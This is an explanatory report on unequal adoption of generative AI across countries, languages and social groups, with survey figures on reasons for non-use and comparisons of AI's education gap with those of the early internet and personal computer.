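Anthropic has found that people in some poorer, less educated countries use Claude for more complex work than users in richer countries do. Its explanation is that early adopters tend to have technical, high-value uses for AI, and they still make up most of the users where few people have adopted it. As adoption spreads, casual users lower the average complexity. A poor country's AI users may therefore be a small professional group, unlike most of the population.

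Basic digital skills are also less common in the South, at 48.2% compared with 70.1% in the North. The effect of skills is hard to separate from that of internet access because people without a connection have little chance to acquire them. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank also lists weak management and institutions as obstacles. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific AI to local needs and languages instead of trying to build the most advanced models.

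### Language

AI models learn mostly from text, so they tend to work worse in low-resource languages, which have little text online. Countries whose languages are well represented in training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of other countries, according to research that Daepp and Slaughter cite. Many countries with low-resource languages are also poor. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Microsoft researchers held income per head, electricity, internet access and age structure constant and found that the share of AI users was still about 20% lower in these countries.

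If a comparable country had a rate of 20%, a country with a low-resource language would have about 16%. Most of the original twofold difference is associated with the other factors. The researchers attribute the remaining 20% to language, but they did not control for occupation or the quality of schooling, which may also be worse in these countries.

South Korea comes close to a test of whether people use AI more when models suddenly improve in their language. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to free users, scored 16, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all users in April 2025 and released GPT-5 that August, and AI use in South Korea rose quickly over the following year. But GPT-4o also brought an image generator, and cartoon-style pictures made with it went viral in South Korea that April. The government was also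 expanding AI in schools and public services. Any of these could have caused part of the rise, and Korean is not a low-resource language.

Japan's experience suggests that good language support is not enough for high use of generative AI. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on a demanding knowledge test in Japanese and 85% on the English version. Use in Japan grew by nearly half between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but the rate is still well below that of the United States.

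Language also affects how people use AI once they have started. Daepp and Slaughter studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, all with at least five conversations. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller.

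Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with how well models performed in it on a multilingual exam. Languages with scores below about 65 were rare, usually less than a hundredth as common as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. African languages averaged 41.3 and were almost absent from the conversations, while European and American languages averaged 64.6.

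People may switch to English because chatbots work badly in their own language. Or the first chatbot users in these countries may have been educated English speakers who would have written in English anyway. The study cannot separate these explanations. Models have also improved in many languages since 2024. If the first explanation is right, better models should bring in people who speak no English and currently get little from AI. If the second is right, those people may also lack the connections or jobs that lead others to use AI.

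### What people in poorer countries use AI for

Early research on the internet found that disadvantaged people used it more for entertainment and less for work or learning. Daepp and Slaughter found the opposite pattern for AI across countries. They used a language model to sort conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure, and its labels agreed with a human reviewer's about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Schooling was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Its correlation with income per head was −0.64, where −1 would mean that schooling fell with every step up in income. Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

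This may be good news for poorer countries, since schooling and work are capital-enhancing uses. But it may only reflect who adopted the chatbot first. If students are usually the earliest users, and poor countries are at an earlier stage of adoption, schooling will dominate there for a while before other uses overtake it. Daepp and Slaughter also suggest that people in rich countries may do their paid work on other, subscription chatbots and use the free one for lighter tasks. The data cover only one chatbot over six months, so they cannot show whether the pattern lasted.

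### Differences within countries

Daepp and Counts also found large regional differences in early Bing searches for ChatGPT in the United States. Search rates were highest in West Coast states and lowest in Appalachia and along the Gulf of Mexico. Counties with high search rates were more urban, richer and better educated. When they adjusted for these traits and for local industries, education was the strongest predictor of search rates. Other research that Daepp and Slaughter cite found a similar gap between cities and rural regions across OECD countries.

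The differences between states have narrowed, at least for Claude. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top five states' share of use per head fell from 30% to 24%, according to Anthropic. If use per head were equal everywhere, their share would be about 10%. Convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now expects states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five.

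US states may be converging while countries are not because Americans mostly share a language and can use the same products at the same prices. Congress and the states regulate AI within one legal system, and nearly everyone has electricity. The remaining differences between states come more from jobs and schooling, and people can move between states or learn from colleagues elsewhere in the same company. Countries differ in all these ways, so the American trend is a poor guide to how quickly countries might converge.

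State averages also show little about rural areas. Use in Georgia could catch up with use in California entirely because of growth in Atlanta, while people in the rest of the state fell further behind.

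## Why people do not use generative AI, and what changes that

Some people cannot use generative AI because they are offline or because an employer or school forbids it. Others could use it but know of nothing they would want it for, or see a use but lack the skill or confidence to try. Still others have considered it and refuse to use it. Non-use is a disadvantage for people who want AI but can't get it. People who refuse it are making a choice, although that choice can also put them at a disadvantage. A stated lack of interest is harder to judge, because someone who has never seen a chatbot do anything useful has little basis for an opinion.

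### The reasons Americans give

In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,502 people who did not use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons applied to them.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
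| Do not trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. If the one-fifth who thought it at least somewhat likely all started, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to nearly 60%.

Pew's list of reasons did not include cost, lack of access or employers' rules, and nearly all respondents took the survey online, so the survey cannot show how many people were unable to get a chatbot. Pew also asked everyone who did not use chatbots, even those who had never heard of them. Overall, 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, which is about a quarter of non-users. Among people 65 and over, 30% had heard nothing, or about two-fifths of non-users in that age group. When these people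 say they aren't interested, they can hardly be judging the product.

Many chatbot users also worry about privacy, so this worry separates them from non-users less sharply than the table suggests. Among all adults, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, which must include at least two-fifths of chatbot users. Such worries may stop people from using AI mainly when they see little to gain from it. Many non-users do not avoid AI altogether. Since 60% of adults read AI search summaries and only 49% use chatbots, at least a fifth of those who don't use chatbots must read the summaries.

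The share of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots fell from 28% in August 2024 to 13% in February 2026, but differences in awareness account for only a small part of the gaps in use. Among people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, about 51% of lower-income and 69% of upper-income adults use them, a gap of 18 percentage points compared with 25 among all adults. The gap between under-30s and people 65 and over falls from 43 points to 37 on the same basis. Awareness probably explains even less than these reductions suggest, because people who have not yet heard of chatbots would likely be less inclined to start using them than others in their group.

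In Italy, Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 373 non-users of chatbots. About 40% did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them, and about 60% preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. In the first group, 70% wanted support in understanding and using chatbots, so their non-use looks more like a disadvantage than a choice. In the second group, 32% had no interest in ever using one, compared with 13% of the first. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. The respondents were volunteers, and 54% of the non-users were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians, so a lack of skill is probably a more common reason for non-use in Italy as a whole than in this sample.

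### Opting out

In June 2025, the Census Bureau used a stricter measure of refusal, asking survey respondents whether they had actively opted out of using AI. Ford and Ford analysed the answers of 2,062 people in households where nobody used AI and found that 32.4% had opted out. They left out another 583 non-users, including those who were not sure. If none of those 583 had opted out, the share would be about a quarter. Both figures are far below the 60% in Italy, partly because the Census Bureau asked about an active decision, while Savoldi and colleagues counted anyone who saw no use for a chatbot. The Census figures also exclude people who refuse AI but live with someone who uses it.

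The table compares the adjusted differences in AI use with those in opting out among non-users.

| Group and baseline | Household uses AI (points) | Non-user has opted out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree, compared with no college | +25.8 | +4.3, not significant |
| Income of $150,000 or more, compared with under $25,000 | +20.9 | +0.2, not significant |
| Aged 50 to 59, compared with 18 to 29 | −13.3 | −7.5, not significant |
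| Aged 70 or over, compared with 18 to 29 | −32.6 | −22.3 |
| Women, compared with men | −5.0 | +7.5 |
| Asian, compared with White | +10.1 | −35.0 |
| Remote workers, compared with others | +12.7 | +10.2 |

Education and income predict who uses AI but hardly predict who has opted out. Most non-users have not decided against AI, and many may have had no occasion to try it. Education and income affect how often people have reason to try it, largely through their jobs. Opting out probably depends more on people's opinions of AI, which don't necessarily vary with income. People aged 70 and over are the least likely to use AI, but the non-users among them are much less likely than young non-users to have opted out, which suggests that many have never considered it.

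Refusal can still vary with education, because the second column covers only non-users. About 58% of people who never went to college live in households that don't use AI, compared with 20% of people with a graduate degree. If a third of the non-users in each group had opted out, refusers would make up about 19% of the first group and 7% of the second. Refusal would then account for about 12 points of the 38-point gap in use, and non-users who had not opted out would account for the other 26.

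A rough estimate suggests that refusal matters more to the gender gap than to the education gap. If about 36% of female non-users and 28% of male non-users had opted out, which fits Ford and Ford's results, refusers would make up about 17% of women and 11% of men. That would account for about 6 of the 8 points between men and women. The estimate is rough because the margin of error on the difference in opt-out rates is about 7 points.

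Ford and Ford conclude that information campaigns suit people who have not opted out and are unlikely to persuade those who have. Remote workers use AI more than others, but remote workers who don't use it are more likely than other non-users to have opted out. Ford and Ford suggest that remote workers may feel employers are imposing AI on them, but this explanation is a guess because the survey did not ask people why they had opted out.

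### Whether refusal is a mistake

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* argues that not using AI can be a reasonable response to its harms, and that women's use should not be judged against men's higher use. In its British survey data on 9,172 people, the gap between men and women in weekly personal use was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. The gap exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally skilled people with strong worries. Worry about AI's effects on society also predicted women's use better than it predicted men's.

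The survey cannot show that worry causes non-use, because people who use AI regularly may come to worry less about it. The 45-point gap also comes from a narrow and probably small subgroup. American women grew more pessimistic about AI in late 2025 but did not use it less.

If the argument is right, training women to use AI would not address their reasons for avoiding it, while better privacy protection and safer products might. But one woman who avoids chatbots for environmental reasons does almost nothing to reduce the harm. If using AI would have helped her career, she alone misses out, so her choice can add to inequality even if it is reasonable.

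### Rules set by employers and schools

Lack of training and employer restrictions keep some people from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers and asked why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it could halve their time. In response, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Among workers who saw large time savings, 82% of financial advisers faced some barrier, compared with 35% of software developers. Financial advisers handle confidential information, and software developers rarely feel they need training.

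The most common barrier for women was a need for training (45%), while employers' restrictions and confidentiality rules held back men more often than women. Lifting the restrictions without offering training might therefore widen the gender gap.

A school ban can have the opposite effect. *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) surveyed 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024. Each student imagined a course that was randomly chosen to either allow or ban generative AI, and said whether they would use it.

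| Course policy | Men who would use AI | Women who would use AI | Point gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| AI banned | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 | 2.4 |

A course ban on AI reduced intended use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women. Women with the best admission grades were especially likely to obey the ban. When the course allowed AI, these women were as likely as men to say they would use it.

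The students were saying what they would do in an imaginary course, and some may have been unwilling to admit they would break a rule. The school's students also use AI more than those on most Norwegian degree programmes. But the result fits other answers in the survey. Only 50% of women disagreed that using AI for course assignments was cheating, compared with 64% of men. In practice, 76% of men and 61% of women used AI at least occasionally. Most of the students answered before the school published clear guidelines, so uncertainty about the rules may have deterred women much as a ban would.

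A ban also affects people unequally if some know how to get around it. Savoldi and colleagues cite research which found that programmers' output fell sharply after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, then recovered once users had found ways around the restrictions. People with less technical skill would have had more trouble doing that.

### Learning what a tool is worth

People cannot know how useful a chatbot will be to them until they try it, and the first few tries may mislead them. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models this process using the web browsing records of a panel of Americans during ChatGPT's first six months. In the model, people looking something up online choose between ChatGPT and a search engine based on which they expect to be more useful. Each use of ChatGPT gives them some evidence of its value, but that evidence is noisy because one answer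 may be excellent and the next wrong.

After each use, people adjust their expectations by a rule called Bayesian updating, which gives experience more weight as it accumulates. In simplified form, a person's belief after n uses is a weighted average of their experience so far and their starting belief. The weight on experience is n / (n + k), where k is larger for people who learn less from each use. After using ChatGPT four times, someone with a k of 4 gives their experience half the weight, while someone with a k of 16 gives it a fifth.

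People who learn slowly can remain non-users permanently. People who think ChatGPT is worse than a search engine rarely use it, so they get little evidence that could change their minds. Ma and colleagues call this a "belief trap". In their simulations, slow learners were much more likely than fast learners to fall into it, even when ChatGPT was equally useful to both.

Younger people, men and people in jobs well suited to AI learned faster and gained more from each use. People without a college education, non-White people and those who searched less in English learned more slowly but gained more per use. "Gain" here means how strongly people came to prefer ChatGPT to a search engine. This is not a direct measure of benefit, because people who struggle with search engines might prefer ChatGPT for that reason alone.

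The model covers 1,344 people who used ChatGPT at least twice. More than 10,000 others in the panel never used it, and 42 used it only once, so the study leaves out most non-users, including anyone who gave up after a single bad answer. Chatbots have improved greatly since early 2023, so a first try is probably less misleading now. The theory is plausible for ChatGPT's first months, but the study is weaker evidence about who avoids AI in 2026.

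If some groups learn more slowly, gaps may also close as they catch up. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that in the occupations where AI could help most, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. It also cites newer evidence that the gender gap was much smaller by late 2025, and raises the possibility that women were only slower to start.

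### Telling people about the benefits

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether telling workers what ChatGPT could do for them would lead them to use it. Within their Danish survey, they showed a randomly chosen group expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. The information changed these workers' beliefs, and the change was still present two weeks later, but it had little effect on their plans to use ChatGPT and none on their actual use. Women responded more strongly than men, but barriers such as the need for training kept them from acting on the information, so the gender gap in use did not narrow.

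The experiment raised expectations and use stayed the same, which is evidence against the idea that low expectations are the main obstacle. But two weeks is a short time to change working habits, and reading an expert's estimate may persuade people less than getting a good answer themselves. Workers who had never used ChatGPT planned to use it for 3.3% of the tasks they thought it could do in half the time, compared with 36.3% for those who had used it before. Trying ChatGPT may have made workers more willing to use it, or the keenest workers may have tried it first.

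### Free access and training

*Are Women Missing Out on AI* reports that a gender gap remains when men and women have equal access. In two field experiments, women were 14% less likely than men to seek advice from an AI on WhatsApp, and 12% less likely to use ChatGPT when offered the chance on Facebook. These gaps are smaller than the 20% that Otis and colleagues found overall, which might mean that equal access narrows the gap somewhat, but the people studied were different. To measure the effect of access on the gap, researchers would also need a group of men and women who did not receive it.

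Ma and colleagues used their model to simulate the effect of training. Simulated slow learners who first used ChatGPT about 200 to 400 times were no more likely than fast learners to fall into the belief trap. News reading about ChatGPT, or the quality of ChatGPT itself, would have had to increase enormously to have much effect. These results support training, but the simulation did not test a course. It assumed that people would complete hundreds of uses, whereas the repeat users in the panel averaged about 1.2 a day, a rate at which 300 uses would take more than eight months. The simulated slow learner was also an extreme case, a non-White woman with no college education, no searches in English and a job to which AI had no relevance.

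Training may not narrow gaps even if it helps everyone. In the Italian survey, people who had received some training rated their knowledge of AI higher than those who had received none, but this difference was significantly smaller among women than among men. Women may judge themselves more harshly, and people who are keen on AI are more likely to seek training, so the survey does not show what effect a course would have. A better test would offer training to a random half of a group of non-users, then check months later whether the gaps by gender, age and education were smaller in that half.

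### Programmes in schools

National programmes that bring AI into schools, such as Estonia's, can reach children whatever their parents earn. They are unlikely to add many users, because most students in Europe already use generative AI. They could still narrow the gender gap, because they replace bans and unclear rules with permission, and the Norwegian women planned to use AI about as much as the men when it was allowed. Clear rules might also help students whose parents can't tell them what is acceptable.

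To judge whether such a programme worked, evaluators would need to record students' use of AI by gender and parents' education, before and after the programme began, because they could learn little from average use. They would also need to compare schools that joined early with similar schools that joined later. Otherwise, they could mistake the general spread of AI for an effect of the programme.

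School programmes could also widen the age gap, because most people over 65 have no school or employer to show them what AI can do.

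## The AI gaps compared with the internet's at the same level of use

In the European Union, the gap in generative AI use between people with high and low education was about 27 percentage points in 2025. It is fairer to compare this gap with the internet's early gaps than with its current ones, which are bound to be small because almost everyone in rich countries is now online. Some researchers compare the two technologies after the same number of years on the market, and others compare them when the same share of people used them.

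### The same number of years after launch

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting years since each had its first mass-market product. They dated the computer from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. Their figures for computers came from a long-running US government survey. For AI, they put very similar questions to more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024.

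Computer use reached about 20% after three years, and internet use reached about 20% after two. Generative AI use was at 39.6% after two years, an estimate that the final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (*Management Science*, 2026) raised to 45%. By the third year it was 54.6%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

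Most of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work, which was 34% for AI and 5% for computers. At work the two were almost level, with 27% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using computers after three. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason. A computer was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while many AI products are free.

The launch dates are a matter of judgement. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the computer's spread look even slower. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

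They also compared who used each technology at work. The rates below come from the working-paper version.

| Workers | AI at work, 2024 | Computer at work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |

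Workers with a bachelor's degree were twice as likely as those without a degree to use AI, and 2.1 times as likely to have used a computer in 1984. The age patterns were also alike, although workers over 50 were somewhat further behind with AI. Only the gender gap was reversed, with women using computers at work more than men in 1984 because so many secretaries and office clerks were women. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that young and educated people are the first to take up almost every new technology, and doubted that access explained the gaps in AI use, since so many people have a computer at work.

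### How speed distorts the comparison

A comparison by years since launch mixes how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads. Two technologies are equally unequal if, for example, graduates' odds of using each one are always four times everyone else's. After two years, the slower one might have reached 10% of non-graduates and 31% of graduates, and the faster one 25% and 57%. If the two groups are the same size, overall use is about 20% for the slower technology and 41% for the faster one, close to the rates for the internet and AI after two years in the American data.

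The fast technology now has a larger gap than the slow one in percentage points (32 against 21) but a smaller gap as a ratio (2.3 against 3.1). A researcher could call it more unequal by the first measure or less unequal by the second. Both descriptions would be misleading, because the slow technology will have exactly the same gaps when it reaches 25% of non-graduates some years later.

Comparing the two technologies at the same level of overall use avoids this problem and doesn't require choosing a launch date. Bick and colleagues' comparison of AI and computers at work happens to do this, because AI in 2024 and computers in 1984 had reached almost the same share of workers. There is no similar coincidence for the internet.

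Comparing gaps at the same level of use leaves out how fast use is growing, so two technologies with identical gaps can leave people waiting for very different lengths of time. If everyone's odds of using a technology double each year, a group whose odds are a quarter of another's is two years behind. If the odds double every three years, the same group is six years behind.

Even for one technology, the size of the divide does not depend on the level of use alone, as Galácz and Smahel argued in a 2007 study of four countries cited by Watanabe. European internet data support this. The education gap in internet use was 27 points in Estonia in 2004, when about half of Estonians were online, and 63 points in Malta in 2007, when 45% of Maltese were.

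### Matching 16 countries

Watanabe's October 2026 study compares AI with the internet country by country. It uses Eurostat's surveys, which have asked about internet use since 2002 and about generative AI since 2025, with the same three-month period and education groups for both.

In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people had used generative AI in 2025. Internet use was closest to that level in 2003, at 36.6%, so Watanabe compared the education gaps in those two years. In 2025, 50.6% of people with high education and 20.2% of people with low education had used generative AI, a gap of 30 points. The rates of internet use in 2003 were 71.2% and 14.9%, a gap of 56 points.

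Watanabe accepted a match only if the two overall rates were within five points of each other. Of the 35 countries with AI figures, 16 had a match: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain, plus North Macedonia and Turkey, which are outside the EU. Their matching internet years run from 2003 to 2010.

Across these 16 countries, the median education gap was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and the gap was smaller for AI in 15 of them. People with high education were typically about 2.8 times as likely as people with low education to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet. This ratio was smaller for AI in 13 countries, and the odds ratio was smaller for AI in 15.

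The table works through four of the countries, including some that do not fit the general pattern.

| Country and technology | Overall use | High education | Low education | Point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, AI, 2025 | 39.4% | 54.1% | 28.0% | 26.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Austria, internet, 2003 | 41.0% | 78.9% | 22.3% | 56.6 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Malta, AI, 2025 | 46.5% | 71.5% | 14.9% | 56.6 | 4.8 | 14 |
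| Malta, internet, 2007 | 45.3% | 91.6% | 28.4% | 63.2 | 3.2 | 27 |
| Romania, AI, 2025 | 17.8% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 31.0 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Romania, internet, 2006 | 20.9% | 65.8% | 1.7% | 64.1 | 39 | 111 |
| North Macedonia, AI, 2025 | 22.0% | 43.8% | 10.5% | 33.3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| North Macedonia, internet, 2004 | 21.1% | 43.9% | 10.8% | 33.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 |

In Austria, the AI gap is smaller than the internet gap on every measure. In Malta, the AI gap is 6.6 percentage points smaller, but the ratio between the two groups' rates is higher, at 4.8 compared with 3.2. Both groups of Maltese used AI less than they had used the internet in 2007, but the rate was about half as high among people with low education and only about a fifth lower among people with high education. The ratio is also slightly higher for AI in Portugal. In North Macedonia, the AI and internet gaps are almost identical.

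Romania's ratio of 39 is unreliable because only 1.7% of Romanians with low education were online in 2006. If the true figure were 2.7%, the ratio would be 24.

### The growing number of graduates

In Malta, both the most and the least educated people used AI less than they had once used the internet, yet overall AI use was slightly higher. This is probably because Malta, like the rest of Europe, has many more highly educated people than it did in the 2000s.

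A change like this can distort the matching. If 15% of adults are highly educated and 75% of them are online, compared with 33% of everyone else, overall internet use is 39%. If the highly educated share rises to 35%, overall use becomes 48%, even though the rate within each group is the same. With today's mix of education, the internet would therefore have reached any overall rate earlier, when fewer people in each group were online and the point gap was probably smaller. Matching on overall use alone picks too late a year for the internet and makes it look more unequal than it should.

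In Watanabe's main analysis, AI's percentage-point gap was typically 27.6 points smaller than the internet's. Watanabe then tried two corrections. The first matched AI and the internet on use among people with medium education instead of overall use, which left eight countries and a typical difference of 10 points. The second recalculated each year's internet use as if the country had already had its 2025 mix of education, which left seven countries and a difference of 11.5 points.

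Much of that drop comes from having fewer countries. Six of the seven countries in the second correction also appear in the main analysis, where their median difference was only about 16 points. The correction itself may therefore account for a fall of about five points, and the change of countries for the rest. With so few countries, Watanabe's interval for each corrected figure is very wide, from about 2 to 42 points. AI's education gap was probably smaller than the internet's in these countries, but the claim that it was half the size is much less certain.

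### Students and age

The presence of students narrowed the education gap in internet use, just as it does in AI use. In the matched countries, students' typical rate of internet use was 85.7%, almost the same as their rate of AI use.

To limit this effect, Watanabe repeated the matching for people aged 25 to 54. AI's point gap was smaller than the internet's in all 12 countries that could be matched, typically by about 22 points. Among people aged 55 to 74, it was smaller in all 18 matched countries, typically by about 20 points. Students can hardly affect either result.

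Applying the same age restriction only to the AI figures changes the result. In an earlier draft, Watanabe limited the AI figures to people aged 25 to 64 but kept the internet figures at 16 to 74, and the ratio was smaller for AI in only 5 of 16 countries. Watanabe rejected this comparison as unfair because it removed students from the AI figures but not the internet figures.

### The ratio result and the missing countries

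The finding on ratios is weaker than the finding on points. If AI's ratio were equally likely to be larger or smaller than the internet's in each country, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. Watanabe then removed five countries whose matching internet year was the first one Eurostat had surveyed, since a better match might have existed before the surveys began. That left a split of 9 to 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6.5% of the time, which is above Watanabe's 5% threshold. Requiring the overall rates to be within 2.5 points gave a split of 7 to 3, which is weaker evidence still.

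Both checks left fewer countries and therefore less certainty, but the median country's AI ratio remained a little over half of its internet ratio, as in the main analysis. The chance percentages are only a rough guide, because the 16 countries are not a random sample and neighbours such as Latvia and Lithuania probably have similar gaps for the same reasons.

The missing countries are a more serious limitation. Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Sweden and seven other EU members did not match because their internet use was already more than five percentage points above their 2025 AI use when usable surveys began. Ireland also did not match. The results therefore describe countries where the internet arrived relatively late.

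The matched countries weakly suggest that the missing ones would show a similar pattern. AI's point gap was typically about 30 points smaller than the internet's in the ten countries matched to an internet year between 2003 and 2005, and about 13 points smaller in the four matched to 2007 or later. If earlier matches tend to produce larger differences, the difference might be larger still in countries that passed the same level in the 1990s. But the four late matches are Cyprus, Greece, Malta and Portugal, and something else that southern European countries share could explain their results.

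Watanabe also could not show that the analysis was planned before the results were known. Researchers often publish their plan in advance so that readers can be sure they did not pick a method to get the answer they wanted. Watanabe's plan is private and is timestamped about six minutes before the first draft of the results. By then, Watanabe had already seen some of the figures and expected AI's gap to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper, and Watanabe released the code and data so that others can rerun the analysis.

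The point gap remained smaller for AI than for the internet however Watanabe changed the matching, so there is little risk that this result depends on a convenient choice of method. The typical difference was 27.4 points when Watanabe estimated internet use between survey years instead of taking the closest year, and 30.9 points with a 12-month measure of internet use. The risk is greater for the ratio, because small changes in the rules decide whether the result passes the test.

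### Online banking as a check

AI might have a smaller education gap than the internet only because it came later, when more people had degrees and almost everyone was used to computers. To test this, Watanabe ran the same comparison on online banking, which also spread after the internet. In 12 of 15 countries, the ratio of use between people with high and low education was larger for online banking than for the internet at the same level of use. The gaps in percentage points were about the same, smaller for banking in eight countries and larger in seven.

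Online banking also came later than the internet, but its education gap was no smaller, so timing alone is unlikely to explain AI's smaller gap. Rising education levels should have affected banking too, so they are a less convincing explanation for the whole difference. But banking is only one comparison, and an imperfect one. People need an account and some money to manage before online banking is useful, while a chatbot requires neither. Online banking also spread well before AI, when education levels had risen less.

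### Chatbot users and Google users

AI users can also be compared with today's internet users. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) examines visits to the 40 most popular generative AI websites, using estimates from the web analytics company Semrush. Nearly half of chatbot users were college graduates, compared with 40% of Google users. Users of AI image and video tools had about the same education as Google users.

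If graduates made up 48% of chatbot users and 40% of all people online, then online graduates were about 1.4 times as likely as other people online to use a chatbot. This ratio is modest and well below those from most surveys, although surveys include people who are offline and Liu and Wang's data do not.

Differences by gender were larger. In early 2024, before the gender gap among ChatGPT users closed, women made up 33% of ChatGPT's users and 48% of Google's. Chatbot users were closer in age to Google users than image or video tool users were. Almost half of video tool users were under 25.

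Semrush guesses people's education from what they do online rather than asking them, and it does not publish its methods. If it treats visits to professional or academic websites as a sign of education, office workers who use chatbots will look more educated than they are. Ford and Ford object in their Phoenix Center bulletin that the data are not a representative sample and may not describe American households. In a follow-up, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) describe Semrush's age and gender profiles as coarse and tentative.

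Even if the profiles are accurate, they bear on a different question from Watanabe's. Google is a mature service that almost everyone online uses, so a new tool's users would be likely to look more educated by comparison, just as internet users would have looked highly educated beside telephone users in 1997. The figures are good evidence that chatbots had not reached the whole online population by 2024, but they cannot show whether AI is more or less unequal than the internet was at a similar stage.

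### Why the studies seem to disagree

Bick and colleagues found that AI's education pattern was much like the computer's, while Watanabe found a gap perhaps half the internet's. A third study, which Watanabe cites, seems at first to support Bick and colleagues. In *On the verge of a digital divide in the use of generative AI?* (2025), Suárez and García-Mariñoso used a national survey of chatbot use in Spain. They found that older people, women and less educated people were behind, and concluded that AI use follows the pattern of earlier digital divides.

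The Spanish findings are compatible. Suárez and García-Mariñoso found that the same groups were ahead with AI as with earlier technologies, while Watanabe measured how far ahead they were. In Spain, people with high education led by 56 points with the internet and by 30 with AI.

The difference between Bick and colleagues' result and Watanabe's probably has more to do with work. In 1984, employers decided which workers had a computer based on the kind of work they did. AI use at work still depends heavily on a person's job, so it is not surprising that graduates' lead is about the same as it was for computers. Internet use in the 2000s also depended on what a household could afford, while price keeps fewer people with low education from trying a chatbot. If this is right, AI use is about as unequal at work as computer use was, but less unequal at home than internet use was.

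The explanation is plausible but untested. Watanabe's figures do not separate use at work from use at home, and Bick and colleagues had no such figures for the internet. The two studies also cover different places. Comparing AI use outside work with internet use at home, at the same overall level of use and in the same country, would help test the explanation.

Watanabe thinks the result fits normalization, the forecast that gaps close as a technology spreads, but only in a narrow sense. A gap that is smaller at the same level of use may not close sooner. Falling prices could remove much of the internet's early gap because cost was part of the cause. If AI's smaller gap comes mainly from people's jobs and interests, cheaper products will do little to reduce it, and it could last longer than a larger gap that depended on price.

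The comparison also covers only whether people used AI at all. Eurostat counts someone who asked ChatGPT one question in three months as a user, just as it counted someone who went online once in 2003.

### Gaps by gender, income and country

There is much less evidence for traits other than education. Watanabe reports that a 2026 working paper from the EU agency Eurofound found a smaller gender gap in AI use than in the use of earlier technologies. The American data on computers don't help with this comparison, because women used computers at work more than men did in 1984.

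The available figures can only illustrate how the income gaps compare. In 1997, American households earning $50,000 to $74,999 were 47.7 percentage points more likely to own a computer than those earning $10,000 to $14,999. In 2026, upper-income adults were 25 points more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots. These gaps were measured at different levels of overall use, one concerns ownership and the other use, and Pew's income groups are much broader than the 1997 brackets. Still, the smaller gap for chatbots is what one would expect if AI's lower price had reduced the income gap.

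The gap between countries is different because people need internet access to use AI. Liu and colleagues estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap would be wider if these figures included people without internet access, who are most common in the poorest countries.

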